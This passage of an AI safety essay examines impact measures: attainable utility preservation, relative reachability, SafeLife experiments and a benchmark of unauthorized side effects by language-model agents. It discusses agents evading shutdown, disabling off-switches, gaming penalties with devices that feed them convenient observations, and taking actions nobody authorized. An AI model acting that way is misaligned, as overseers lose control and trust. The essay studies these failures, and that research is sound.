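The original theory selects all four states. The revised score is highest when the two weak states share a cell, because they have identical effects and separating them only adds duplication. An impact measure with these three cells would count moving a strong storm to the other shore but not moving a weak one. That seems reasonable unless a weak storm can also flood the city.

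The table also supports Hoel's remark about lumpability, that passing a consistency test shows that a large-scale description is valid but not that it contributes anything causal. Sorting by strength alone gives a description that passes the test, but its causal relations are weaker than those of the four original states.

Critics of the original theory, including Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, objected to its equal weighting of states. In the storm example, equal weighting makes weak storms half the trials when there are four states, but only a third after the merger. Weighting the states by how often they occur in the long run makes two thirds of the storms weak at either scale. The four states then score 0.145 and the three cells 0.139, so the emergence disappears.

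Hoel still recommends equal weights. Otherwise, he argues, the strength of the causal link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. He also shows that the system with two groups still has emergence when he uses observed frequencies at both scales. So the revised theory doesn't need equal weights to find emergence, but the choice of weights can still affect which scale scores higher.

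The review *Emergence* (2025) includes the complaint that the original theory requires someone to choose a coarse-graining strategy in advance. Hoel avoids this in principle by searching all the consistent partitions. Large systems have too many partitions to search, so he proposes shortcuts for estimating the gain.

The hardest case for this approach is a deterministic world in which no two states have the same successor. Its microscopic description already scores 1, so merging states cannot raise the score. Hoel accepts that causal emergence then vanishes, but argues that this would apply only to a closed model of the entire universe, where nobody outside could intervene and talk of causes would lose its meaning. The models scientists use contain noise and shared causes.

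This is a fair defence of causal emergence as a tool for science. For an impact measure, it makes the preferred scale depend on how much noise the model contains. If an agent replaced a noisy model of the air with a nearly exact one, the preferred scale would move towards exact states, where the penalty stops distinguishing between plans.

### A stored key and a spinning asteroid

Suppose a hospital keeps its records in an encrypted archive that opens only with a random 256-bit key. It splits the key into two parts and stores them on drives in different cities. The first part is a random string, and the second is the exclusive-or of that string and the key. Each part looks random by itself, but together they restore the key. If an agent overwrites the 256 bits of either part with new random ones, nobody can open the archive again.

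Sorting the drives' microstates by temperature gives self-contained dynamics, because tomorrow's temperature doesn't depend on which bits are stored. Overwriting part of the key then has no effect on the score. Sorting by every stored bit also gives self-contained dynamics, but then overwriting part of the key counts the same as overwriting 256 random bits of junk elsewhere on the drive.

Natural latents don't do better. The two parts of the key are independent, so a constant meets both conditions for a natural latent across the two drives, and the damage doesn't change a constant. If we instead look for a natural latent between one drive today and the same drive tomorrow, every bit persists, so the latent includes all the junk along with that drive's part of the key. Causal emergence has the same difficulty. Each pattern of stored bits leads to the same pattern a moment later, so describing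 the drives bit by bit already gets the top score, and the score doesn't distinguish the parts of the key from anything else on the drives.

Mutations are partly different because living things copy them. A single-base change in the gene for one part of haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease in people who inherit two copies of it. If the change is present in a fertilized egg, growth copies it into almost every cell of the body, so any two tissue samples reveal it and it becomes a natural latent. But growth just as faithfully copies the several dozen other new mutations that a typical child has, and most of those have no noticeable effect. A measure over natural latents would count all of these mutations equally, including the sickle-cell one.

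Shalizi and Moore's procedure could pick out both the key and the harmful mutation. An observer who starts with whether doctors can open the archive will find that their access tomorrow depends on whether the stored parts still match, and will add that as a variable. An observer who starts with the child's health will add the mutation. But in both cases the observer started with something that matters to people.

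The opposite error is just as easy to make. A lifeless, uncatalogued asteroid might turn once every eight hours. Its rotation rate tomorrow depends on its rate today and hardly at all on the motion of its atoms, so the rate has its own dynamics. The same rate can be measured from rocks on opposite sides of the asteroid, and given that rate, the rocks' atoms move independently, so the rate is approximately a natural latent. Today's rate also determines tomorrow's almost perfectly, so the causal relation gets about the highest score possible on Hoel's measure.

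If a probe pushes off from this asteroid and measurably slows its rotation, the total variation distance for the rotation rate is close to 1. If the list of variables contained only temperatures, rotation rates and other robust quantities, the probe's push would get nearly the maximum penalty, while the overwriting that destroyed the hospital's archive would get none.

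## Measuring lost abilities instead of changed states

Overwriting half of the hospital's key matters because the doctors can no longer open their archive. Slowing the asteroid's spin matters to nobody, since no one's plans depend on it. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argues that researchers went wrong by asking how different two worlds are. On his view, an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want.

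In one of Turner's examples, stars that nobody could ever reach are jumbled, which changes the positions of vastly many particles but isn't a big deal to anyone. Another example is a $20,000 bonus, which feels just as important to people who don't know what anything is made of as to people who do. Turner grants that something must physically change for an event to have an impact, but he thinks most physical changes have none.

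### A penalty on attainable values

In Turner's method, *attainable utility preservation*, designers give an agent a task and a set of *auxiliary goals*. The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, but it receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. They compare this with the value after ∅, which means doing nothing for one step:

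Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) keeps the units sensible. It can be the sum of all the attainable values after doing nothing, or the penalty for some mild reference action.

Take the vase on the shortest path across a room, and treat each route as a single action. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with these attainable values:

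| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk round the vase | Walk through the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange flowers in the vase | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Reach the window | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Water a plant | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The values after doing nothing add up to 2.7, so the scaled penalties are about 0.015 for walking round and 0.34 for walking through. If the task reward is 0.9 for the longer route, 1 for the shorter one and 0 for staying put, the agent walks round the vase for any λ between about 0.31 and 60.

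Both routes stir the air and leave its molecules in different places. None of the three attainable values depends on where the molecules are, so the stirring adds nothing to the measured impact.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because Turner and his co-authors were thinking of an agent that expects people to switch it off. Once it is off, it can't pursue any goal, so avoiding the shutdown raises all its attainable values. If the penalty covered only losses, the agent could evade its operators without being penalized.

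Comparing with doing nothing *now*, rather than with never having acted, removes another bad incentive. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it to the edge and break it. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase is broken in that world, so the agent can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. If the baseline is reset at every step, the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this baseline can miss other side effects. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty by comparison.

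Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, each built to tempt the agent into one mistake, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it can't be moved out. By default, the agent had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state of the grid a random reward between 0 and 1. In the crate world, five of these goals were enough to prevent the mistake. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values rise and fall together across goals, so that protecting the values of a few arbitrary goals also protects the value of the goal people care about. The version that learned by trial and error, without planning ahead, still disabled its off-switch, because the benefit of doing so came too late to show up in a one-step comparison.

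### Keeping exact states within reach

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, also looks at what remains possible, but it asks which states the agent could still bring about. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ, which is at most 1, makes slow routes count for less. If γ = 1, this is just the highest probability with which the agent could ever reach y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

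d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Here s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states.

The paper's worked example has two vases and four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. Once it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4. An earlier kind of measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the maximum penalty of 1 in either case. Under that measure, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other. In the paper's grid worlds, the earlier measure failed to keep a box out of a corner with any of the baselines tested, while relative reachability and attainable utility both came close to the best possible performance.

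Under certain conditions, relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility in which each state has one auxiliary goal, which rewards only reaching that state.

The average over states depends on how finely the designers describe them. Suppose there is one vase, either intact or broken. Breaking it makes one of the two states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. If the description instead distinguishes 99 arrangements of the shards, which nobody can turn into one another, breaking the vase leaves the agent with only one of 100 states. The penalty rises to 0.99, although the damage is the same.

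With exact physical states, the measure breaks down altogether. Suppose that after waiting, the agent could have reached F exact states of the world. Any action stirs the air, and from then on the world never passes through any of those states. The reachability of each one drops to zero, so with γ = 1

d = F / |S|

for walking round the vase and for burning down the house alike. As in Filan's data-centre case, the agent then either stays idle or acts as if there were no penalty.

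Krakovna and colleagues deal with large state spaces in an appendix. If the agent can't reach y itself, it gets partial credit for reaching something similar. With γ = 1, reachability becomes the highest long-run value the agent can achieve of

E[e^(−δ)]

where δ is the distance between the state the agent is in and the state y.

The measured loss then depends on the distance δ. If δ counts only the vases that differ, an agent that has broken the vase can never get closer to the intact state than δ = 1, so reachability falls from 1 to e⁻¹, or 0.37. But suppose δ also includes 50 units for differences in the air that nobody can undo. Reachability then falls from e⁻⁵⁰ to e⁻⁵¹, a loss of only about 10⁻²². To avoid this, the designers have to give vases more weight than air in δ, which amounts to choosing variables again. Turner made this objection to relative reachability in 2018, in *Towards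 a New Impact Measure*, where he said the method needed both a sensible representation of the world and a perfect distance metric.

### Whether a set of goals is a coarse-graining

Turner believed his own method needed neither. *Towards a New Impact Measure* introduces it with an idealized version whose auxiliary goals are all computable utility functions. These functions score sequences of the agent's actions and observations, so nobody has to specify what the world consists of. Turner ticks "value-agnostic" and "representation-agnostic" in a list of properties he thinks the measure has, but notes that a tick can mean anything from "probably true" to "provably true".

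Spending a planet's resources on paperclips reduces an agent's power to achieve nearly every other goal, and seizing resources increases its power to achieve nearly any goal. Turner therefore conjectured that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters for an advanced agent. A random set might be enough, or even a single goal that gives a reward of 1 while the agent is switched on. For less advanced agents, he expected to need goals related to their surroundings, such as cleaning and stacking pallets for a robot on a factory floor.

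Krakovna was not convinced, because she expected the random goals in such a measure to mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. Nearly all the differences between possible states of the world are of that kind. Filan argued more generally that the distribution of goals is effectively a representation. If it is too unlike the one people care about, either the agent can't do anything realistic without exceeding its limit, or the penalty fails to stop the harm.

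A rough calculation suggests that both positions are partly right. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives every exact state of the world its own random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent can't tell which of N equally likely exact states a plan will produce. The plan's expected reward is then an average of N random numbers, which typically lies about 0.3/√N away from 0.5. If N is 10²⁰, which is far too low for real air, this distance is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Call this distance one unit. In a deterministic and reversible world, N is the same for every plan, because two exact states never merge into one.

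Different plans leave the air in different exact states, so their expected rewards are unrelated random draws. The attainable value is the highest of these draws, which with a million plans is on average 4.9 units above 0.5.

If the agent still has a million plans after acting, they lead to new exact states and so amount to a million new draws. The best of them typically differs from the old best by about 0.3 units, and this difference is the penalty, whether the agent made a paperclip or caused an ice age that left its own options open. If the action instead cuts the agent's options to a thousand plans, the best draw is only 3.2 units above 0.5, and the penalty is about 1.6 units.

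Dividing by the sum of attainable values makes all of these penalties negligible. *Towards a New Impact Measure* divides instead by the penalty for making one paperclip. On that scale, the penalty is one for the ice age and about six for the lost options. Random goals can thus be used to detect a large change in the agent's own power even in a chaotic world, which supports Turner. But they give the ice age the same penalty as the paperclip, which leads to Filan's dilemma: the agent can't do anything unless the limit is high enough to allow a paperclip, and such a limit also allows the ice age.

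The formal definition also settles part of the dispute, because it shows that attainable utility preservation does coarse-grain outcomes. Turner and colleagues describe their penalty as a distance in a space where each dimension is the attainable value of one auxiliary goal. Two worlds with the same attainable values occupy the same point in this space, so they belong to the same cell and moving between them incurs no penalty. Designers therefore choose the cells by choosing the goals. Armstrong and Levinstein's set of utility functions coarse-grained the world in much the same way, although their measure used the utility people should expect rather than the utility the agent could attain.

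Measuring lost abilities may still be a better way to choose which details count. Krakovna conceded that abilities can persist in a chaotic world where states do not. For example, if one auxiliary goal rewards the presence of vases, breaking a vase makes that goal harder to satisfy no matter how the air has moved. She expected chaos to cause no further trouble once someone found a set of goals that irrelevant details don't dominate.

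The hospital's archive shows why that condition matters. Suppose the auxiliary goals give random rewards to patterns of bits on one drive, and the agent can write whatever it likes there. Overwriting half of the key incurs no penalty, because the agent can still write the highest-reward pattern afterwards. A goal of displaying a patient's record would detect the damage, but only if the agent could otherwise have opened the archive. The formula measures the *agent's* abilities, which Turner uses as a stand-in for human abilities, which he considers too complicated to formalize. The stand-in fails whenever people can do something that the agent can't.

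Readers of *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* pointed out other ways that measuring impact depends on a representation of the world. One noted that a utility function takes its inputs from somebody's model of the world, which may contain things that don't exist. If people care about the happiness of ghosts, an agent could preserve their ability to believe that ghosts are happy, which invites deceit, but it's unclear what it would mean to preserve their ability to actually make ghosts happy. Turner agreed that the formal version wasn't yet right for use as an explicit objective. Another reader thought the AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to judge impact in Turner's sense. A third replied that a rough understanding might be enough, because a slightly wrong auxiliary goal should do much less harm than a slightly wrong main goal.

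Goals that score observations also don't directly measure what happens. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several tricks that readers had found for exploiting this. In one, the agent builds a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it matching observations. This keeps all the auxiliary values unchanged while the agent pursues its main goal without restraint. Turner suggested penalizing any step that doesn't help with the main goal, but called his argument for this speculative.

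### SafeLife and its score

The largest test of the method, in 2020, used SafeLife, a set of computer-generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of the game's grid is alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Small differences can grow into completely different patterns. SafeLife adds an agent that walks around, creates and destroys cells, and earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns, which earn the agent nothing but are easy to wreck on its way.

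The side-effect score works as follows:

1. Take the starting board and run it for as many steps as the episode lasted, without the agent.
2. Take the actual board at the end of the episode.
3. Compare the positions of the green cells on the two boards using the *earth mover's distance*, the least total work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance.

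An agent that never disturbs a green cell scores zero, and as a rule of thumb each disturbed pattern adds about 4. A pattern that ends up one square away adds less to the score than one that ends up far away, a difference that total variation distance would not reflect.

Comparing two single boards makes sense for green patterns, since they stay as they are if nobody touches them. But some levels contain *spawners*, which produce yellow cells at random, so yellow patterns differ between two runs even if the agent never goes near them. SafeLife therefore compares two distributions of yellow cells, each built from 1,000 samples, which averages out most of the randomness of any one moment. Because some noise remains, an agent that leaves the yellow cells alone still scores about 0.1 after its score is divided by the greatest possible damage.

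The score is a coarse-graining that its designers chose. It includes green cells because they decided that green stands for what people value, and it ignores the grey and red cells that the agent has to change. Averaging over samples plays the role that average temperature plays for air.

The designers also tried a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In one task with spawners, a moderate penalty reduced damage to green patterns from 0.28 to 0.23 but increased disturbance of yellow ones from 0.09 to 0.91. The agent destroyed new yellow cells as they formed because each one took the board further from its starting state.

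### One auxiliary goal from a learned encoding

Random goals of the earlier kind were impractical in SafeLife. Its levels have billions of states where the older grid worlds had dozens, and the agent would have needed an enormous amount of experience to learn how well it could pursue a goal that paid a random amount for each of them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, let a neural network produce the goal instead:

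1. For 100,000 steps the agent moves at random and records what it sees, a window of 25 by 25 squares.
2. An *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, learns to squeeze each view into a single number.
3. That number becomes the reward for the only auxiliary goal. The agent spends a million steps learning how well it could pursue it.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps the agent trains on its task with the penalty, whose strength λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

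The network keeps whatever information best helps it reconstruct the views. No one specifies that green patterns matter or what the number should represent. But reducing 625 squares to one number merges a vast number of views, so the encoding is itself a coarse-graining, and it depends on the statistics of what the agent saw.

The authors compared this agent with four others. Two had no penalty and used the standard learning algorithms PPO and DQN. A third, "naive" agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting value. The last had an auxiliary goal that combined the squares in a blurred view using random weights, without an autoencoder. The table gives the encoded-goal agent's results relative to PPO.

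| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO | Reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The naive agent caused less damage than this in two of the three tasks without spawners, though it earned less reward. That is unsurprising, since the agent causes every cell change in a world that doesn't change by itself. In the task with spawners, it wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. This is the closest the experiments come to showing that a penalty on exact states fails in a world that changes by itself. It isn't a clean demonstration, because the naive agent also used the starting board as its baseline, and that alone would penalize it for every yellow cell that appeared.

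The random weights did poorly in the three tasks without spawners, and in two of them they caused about as many side effects as an unpenalized agent. But with spawners, they cut side effects by 48% and matched the encoded goal on reward. The encoding generally helped, but a rather arbitrary goal could also work, which gives some support to Turner's view.

Further runs on the easiest building task make the headline figures look less reliable. In those runs, the standard settings left 52% of PPO's side effects rather than 28%. In the main comparison, each agent trained on eight levels and was tested on the same eight. When every episode took place in a new level instead, the best trade-off was about a 22% reduction in side effects at the same reward.

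The results with more goals are a bigger problem for the theory. If protecting random goals protects what people value, adding goals should protect more of it. This held in the small grid worlds. In SafeLife, two goals worked about as well as one, but with four the average reward fell from 30.9 to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose from 2.2 to 3.8. With eight, the agent earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised and had no firm explanation. They also wondered whether their single goal helped partly by speeding up learning, since the penalized agent sometimes learned its task faster than PPO did. If so, some of the benefit came from faster learning rather than from preserving abilities.

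### What a grid world leaves out

SafeLife is chaotic, but it has no detail finer than its squares, so an autoencoder that compresses a view to one number can't use that number to track molecules. In the real world, nearly all the differences between exact states are too fine for people to care about. The experiments don't test whether a random or learned goal would pick out the right level of detail there, which is the step Krakovna's objection is about.

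The levels are easier in other ways too. Green patterns don't move, so an agent can avoid side effects by not touching them, and it can always safely do nothing. The agents are also weak learners that do damage by accident, and none of them could find a device like the one that feeds an agent convenient observations. The paper notes that the penalty may miss effects far from the agent if they don't change the agent's auxiliary values.

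### From grid worlds to office software

Later work has used the formula more than it has tested the idea behind it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an attainable-utility penalty in a proof that an ideal assistant would always begin with the action of least impact, but the proof takes the auxiliary goals as given. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces attainable values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, that compare each proposed action with a cautious default. This makes the penalty practical for such agents, but what counts then depends on the overseers.

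The side effects of language-model agents are now easy to observe. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a trap, such as an ambiguous request or a chance to write to the wrong person. An automatic check of the agents' recorded actions found that in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent took an action with side effects that nobody had authorized. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other traps. The rate also varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed about the same share of their tasks.

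For each task, the benchmark's designers specified what the user had authorized, so the benchmark counts a message to the wrong recipient but not the heat from the mail server. It doesn't need a baseline, auxiliary goals or an estimate of how much the agent changed the world. This approach works because an office task has few possible actions and a user whose permissions can be written down. For an agent that cools a data centre, there is no comparable list of authorized effects on the weather.

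## Whether a choice of variables can be free of values

The designers of SafeLife and of the office benchmark decided in advance which effects counted. Several AI safety researchers suspect that someone always has to make a decision of this kind. Their reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. A measure of how different two worlds are has to give some differences more weight than others.
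2. Logic doesn't determine the weights.
3. Physical criteria rule out some weightings but leave several open.
4. Designers want the weighting that tracks what matters to people.

If all four premises are true, the choice of variables depends on human values. The premises don't imply that the choice is arbitrary or that making it requires knowing everything people value.

### Equal weights are still weights

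A coarse-graining is the simplest kind of weighting. It gives a weight of 1 to differences between cells and 0 to differences within them. A measure on exact states weights all differences equally, which is also a choice, though it may look neutral. In a chaotic world, equal weights give every action about the same score.

Requiring a plan to score low under every possible weighting doesn't avoid the need to choose. No plan would pass, because for any action that moves a molecule, some weighting depends on that molecule alone. The requirement is useful only if somebody limits it to sensible weightings. Armstrong and Levinstein have the same difficulty, because they look for features that stay similar under many "natural" metrics but don't say what makes a metric natural.

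### Three worlds and eight predicates

The best-known argument that logic can't settle the weights is the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in 1969. If every possible predicate counts equally, a duckling has exactly as much in common with a swan as with another duckling.

Three possible worlds are enough to show why. In world A the agent does nothing. In world B it stirs the air in a hospital's server room. In world C it stirs the air and also destroys the hospital's archive. Two predicates that are true of the same worlds count as one, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates:

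| The predicate is true of | Shared by A and B | Shared by A and C | Shared by B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world | | | |
| A only | | | |
| B only | | | |
| C only | | | |
| A and B | Yes | | |
| A and C | | Yes | |
| B and C | | | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every pair of worlds shares exactly two predicates and differs on exactly four, which are true of one world and false of the other. With n worlds there are 2ⁿ predicates, of which any two worlds share 2ⁿ⁻² and differ on 2ⁿ⁻¹. An impact measure that counted changed predicates would therefore score both stirring the air and destroying the archive as 4. This is the same failure as Yudkowsky's count of affected particles, but it doesn't depend on chaos or any other fact about physics.

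Quine (1969) thought we don't solve the problem by saying that most of these predicates aren't real properties, because we then have to settle what counts as a property. Counting shared sets can't define similarity either, because any two things belong together to any number of sets.

In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson examines several rules that might settle it. One rule drops every predicate that nothing satisfies. In the example, this removes only the predicate that is true of no world, so each pair of worlds still shares two predicates.

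A stricter rule comes from the metaphysician David Armstrong (not the Stuart Armstrong of the impact penalty). If something has the properties a and b, then "a and b" also counts as a property, but "not a" never does, and neither does "a or b" when a and b are different. Following the philosopher John Bacon, Blumson shows that under this rule each thing can have only one property. Logically, a is the same as "a or (a and b)", and b is the same as "b or (a and b)", so if a thing had two different properties, at least one of them would be a forbidden "or" property. Two things with different properties therefore share none, and their degree of resemblance is again the same for every such pair, this time zero.

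Blumson's own solution is to keep all the predicates and weight them. The weight of a predicate is

w(a) = 1 − p(a)

where p measures how "peculiar" the predicate is. It is never negative, it equals 1 for a predicate that is true of everything, and for incompatible predicates it satisfies p(a or b) ≥ p(a) + p(b). It follows that "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", while "red or square" weighs at most as much.

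Logic therefore restricts the weights without determining them, much as the axioms of probability restrict a forecaster's probabilities but don't give the chance of rain. Blumson contrasts Nelson Goodman, who took the weights to be subjective degrees of importance, with David Lewis, who took them to be objective degrees of naturalness.

### Grue and the choice of vocabulary

Designers would count changes in a few predicates rather than in all of them, but the count would then depend on which predicates they chose. Suppose one list contains "it is raining" and "the hospital's archive opens". Another list keeps the first predicate and replaces the second with "match", which is true when the two original predicates are both true or both false. Without the agent, the day is dry and the archive opens.

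| World | Changes in rain and archive | Changes in rain and match | Changes in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, archive opens | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dry, archive lost | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rain, archive lost | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both short lists distinguish the same four worlds, but in the second, a shower counts as a bigger change than losing the archive. If the list includes all three questions, every other world is equally far from the baseline. Total variation distance over the four cells is the same for either short list, so the problem affects only measures that score variables separately or count how many have changed.

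To someone who grew up with "rain" and "match", "the archive opens" would sound as contrived as "match" sounds to us. They could define it as the case where "rain" and "match" are both true or both false.

Goodman invented the most famous example of this symmetry. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", although the first implies that the emeralds nobody examines in time are blue. *Bleen* swaps the colours, and one can define green from grue and bleen as easily as grue from green and blue. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proves a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

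Armstrong and Levinstein encountered the grue problem when they tried to get useful work out of low-impact AIs. In their example, two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that must deflect an asteroid. Each AI assumes that the other is switched off and aims for low impact. The laser would then miss, so each AI can output its coordinate without expecting to change anything. This fails if the AIs can see each other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore wanted an AI to learn general concepts of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", for the case where the other AI is off, and then apply them when it is on.

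A concept such as "if the other AI is off, nothing happens, and if it is on, a nuclear war starts" is a problem because it describes low impact well as long as the other AI is off. Armstrong and Levinstein would like to exclude it as artificial, but they found no easy way to separate artificial categories from natural ones.

Armstrong tried again in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories and reduced impact*. If X is the event that the other AI is on, "nuclear war" should count as a natural category and "nuclear war XOR X", which is true when exactly one of the two is true, should not. The informal rule that X must not appear in a category's definition can't separate them, because anyone who starts with the second category needs X to define nuclear war. Armstrong's eventual formula instead relied on how the evidence people expect to find would change their beliefs about X and about each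 category.

### Where else weights could come from

The ugly duckling theorem and grue show that formal logic alone can't determine which variables to use. This doesn't mean the choice must depend on human values, because the weights given to different variables might also come from limits on what anyone can observe, from simplicity or from physics.

In *Grue, bleen and natural categories*, Armstrong explains the difference between green and grue by what people can observe. Someone can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but has to know the date to tell whether it is grue. *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* reverses this by imagining a planet whose diamonds glow green when only its green suns are up and blue when its blue sun is up. The people there find grue as ordinary as green, and think bleen could be made only with a timer and a screen. On another planet, with one major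 green sun and many minor blue ones, bleen is ordinary. Both populations got their categories from what their suns made easy to recognize, not from deciding what matters.

Ease of observation favours some sets of variables over others without any appeal to values, but it can't separate important variables from unimportant ones that are just as easy to observe. A machine can read the bits of an encrypted archive's key as easily as junk bits on the same drive, so ease of observation gives both the same weight.

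Simplicity has a similar limit. *Nelson Goodman on the Concept of Logical Simplicity* uses a result of the logician Alfred Tarski to criticize measures of how complex a set of basic predicates is. There is no limit to how much two interchangeable sets can differ in measured complexity. Description length has a milder version of this problem, since the difference in length between any two given languages is limited, but no single limit covers every pair.

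Physics goes furthest towards a choice of variables that is free of values. Lewis's standard examples of natural properties are the charges, masses and spins of particles. Blumson notes that everyday objects don't usually resemble each other in these respects. An impact measure that used only these properties would again be a measure on exact states. Criteria for large-scale variables do better, but strong lumpability can allow several partitions of one system, and natural latents include an asteroid's spin but miss an archive's key. In a comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, one reader argues that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. If so, physics offers a few distinct options instead of a continuous range, but someone still has to choose among them.

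The premise about physical criteria is thus supported by examples but has not been proved. Every criterion proposed so far leaves a choice open, but a better one might not. In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky accepts that which variables are important depends on values, and describes the answer as complicated and fragile. He has a similar hope, though, that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training, even though "avoid bad side effects" does not.

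Yudkowsky also sees an obstacle to choosing variables without relying on values. An AI that cures cancer should let people notice that they are well, let hospitals lose income and let the population grow. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should not release radioactivity. All of these effects are consequences of completing the task, and the easiest way to tell which ones the AI should allow is to ask which ones people mind.

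Yudkowsky considers a value-free test that would let an AI cause whatever most ways of doing its task would cause. Most ways of painting cars pink lead people to notice the new colour, so the test would allow that effect, but it would rule out self-replicating paint, which only a few ways involve. However, an AI that followed this test when shutting down a nuclear plant might aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown, when it should do more than is typical to prevent a leak. Yudkowsky leaves open whether some other value-free test would work.

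### Tracking what matters

The premise that designers want variables that track what matters nearly restates the purpose of an impact measure. Naiff and Goel write that a meaningful definition of impact depends on which changes people care about. In *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?* (2021), Armstrong says that people want an AI to avoid large or dangerous impacts, and that human values define both "large" and "dangerous".

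But a variable can track things people value even if no one values the variable itself. Naiff and Goel point out that even someone who doesn't care about the moon would count its disappearance as a huge impact, because of everything that would follow. Armstrong and Levinstein's list includes the rotation of Io to help catch an AI that is gaining power, which doesn't require anyone to value Io's rotation.

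We need values to judge whether a list of variables is good, but not necessarily to justify each entry. For example, once someone has said roughly which harms to people to look for, a physicist could work out whether the moon's disappearance would cause them.

Designers can also supply values without writing them down. For the version of their penalty that compares expected utilities, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, assemble a set of utility functions that probably includes those people have or might have. Nobody would need to say which function is correct. But the AI would need to understand people well to assemble the set, and the penalty would work only if the AI did so honestly.

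### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is hard to design an impact measure that is objective, safe and useful all at once. By his definitions, an objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the AI do its job. In his view, researchers working on impact measures clearly aim for objectivity and safety but usually say little about usefulness.

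Filan's case of the data centre and the hurricanes contains an example of each pair:

| Variable and penalty | What the agent does | Objective | Safe | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact place of every landfall, μ above 1 | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact place of every landfall, μ below 1 | Attacks industrial countries | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurricanes reaching industrial coasts, μ above 0.1 | Cools the building normally | No | Yes | Yes |

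"Useful" here means only that the agent cools the building. The variable in the last row isn't objective, because whoever chose it had to know that people live and work on industrial coasts and would mind a hurricane there.

Shah expects a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two aims, but doesn't claim to have proved that it is unavoidable. Krakovna doubts that a measure can be both useful and fully independent of values, because it seems difficult to filter out irrelevant details, such as the positions of air molecules, automatically. But she doesn't think independence from values is very important in itself. She cares more about whether designing an impact measure is easier than *value learning*, in which a system works out what people want in general.

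### How much of human values it takes

Filan is less hopeful about this comparison. He finds it hard to see how an impact measure could work in the real world unless its representation is very close to the one people use to judge how good a world is. He suspects that building such a representation would take human input similar to what value learning needs. Once designers had it, they could do value learning and drop the impact measure. Filan calls this an impression more than a belief.

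A rough count supports Filan up to a point. Suppose designers have to sort a million possible worlds into 1,000 cells, and no pattern makes one sorting more likely than another. Specifying the cells takes about 10 million bits. Specifying how people rank the 1,000 cells takes only about 8,500 more. The cells therefore account for more than 99.9% of the information needed to rank the worlds. Human values surely have patterns, which would make both numbers smaller and could change their ratio.

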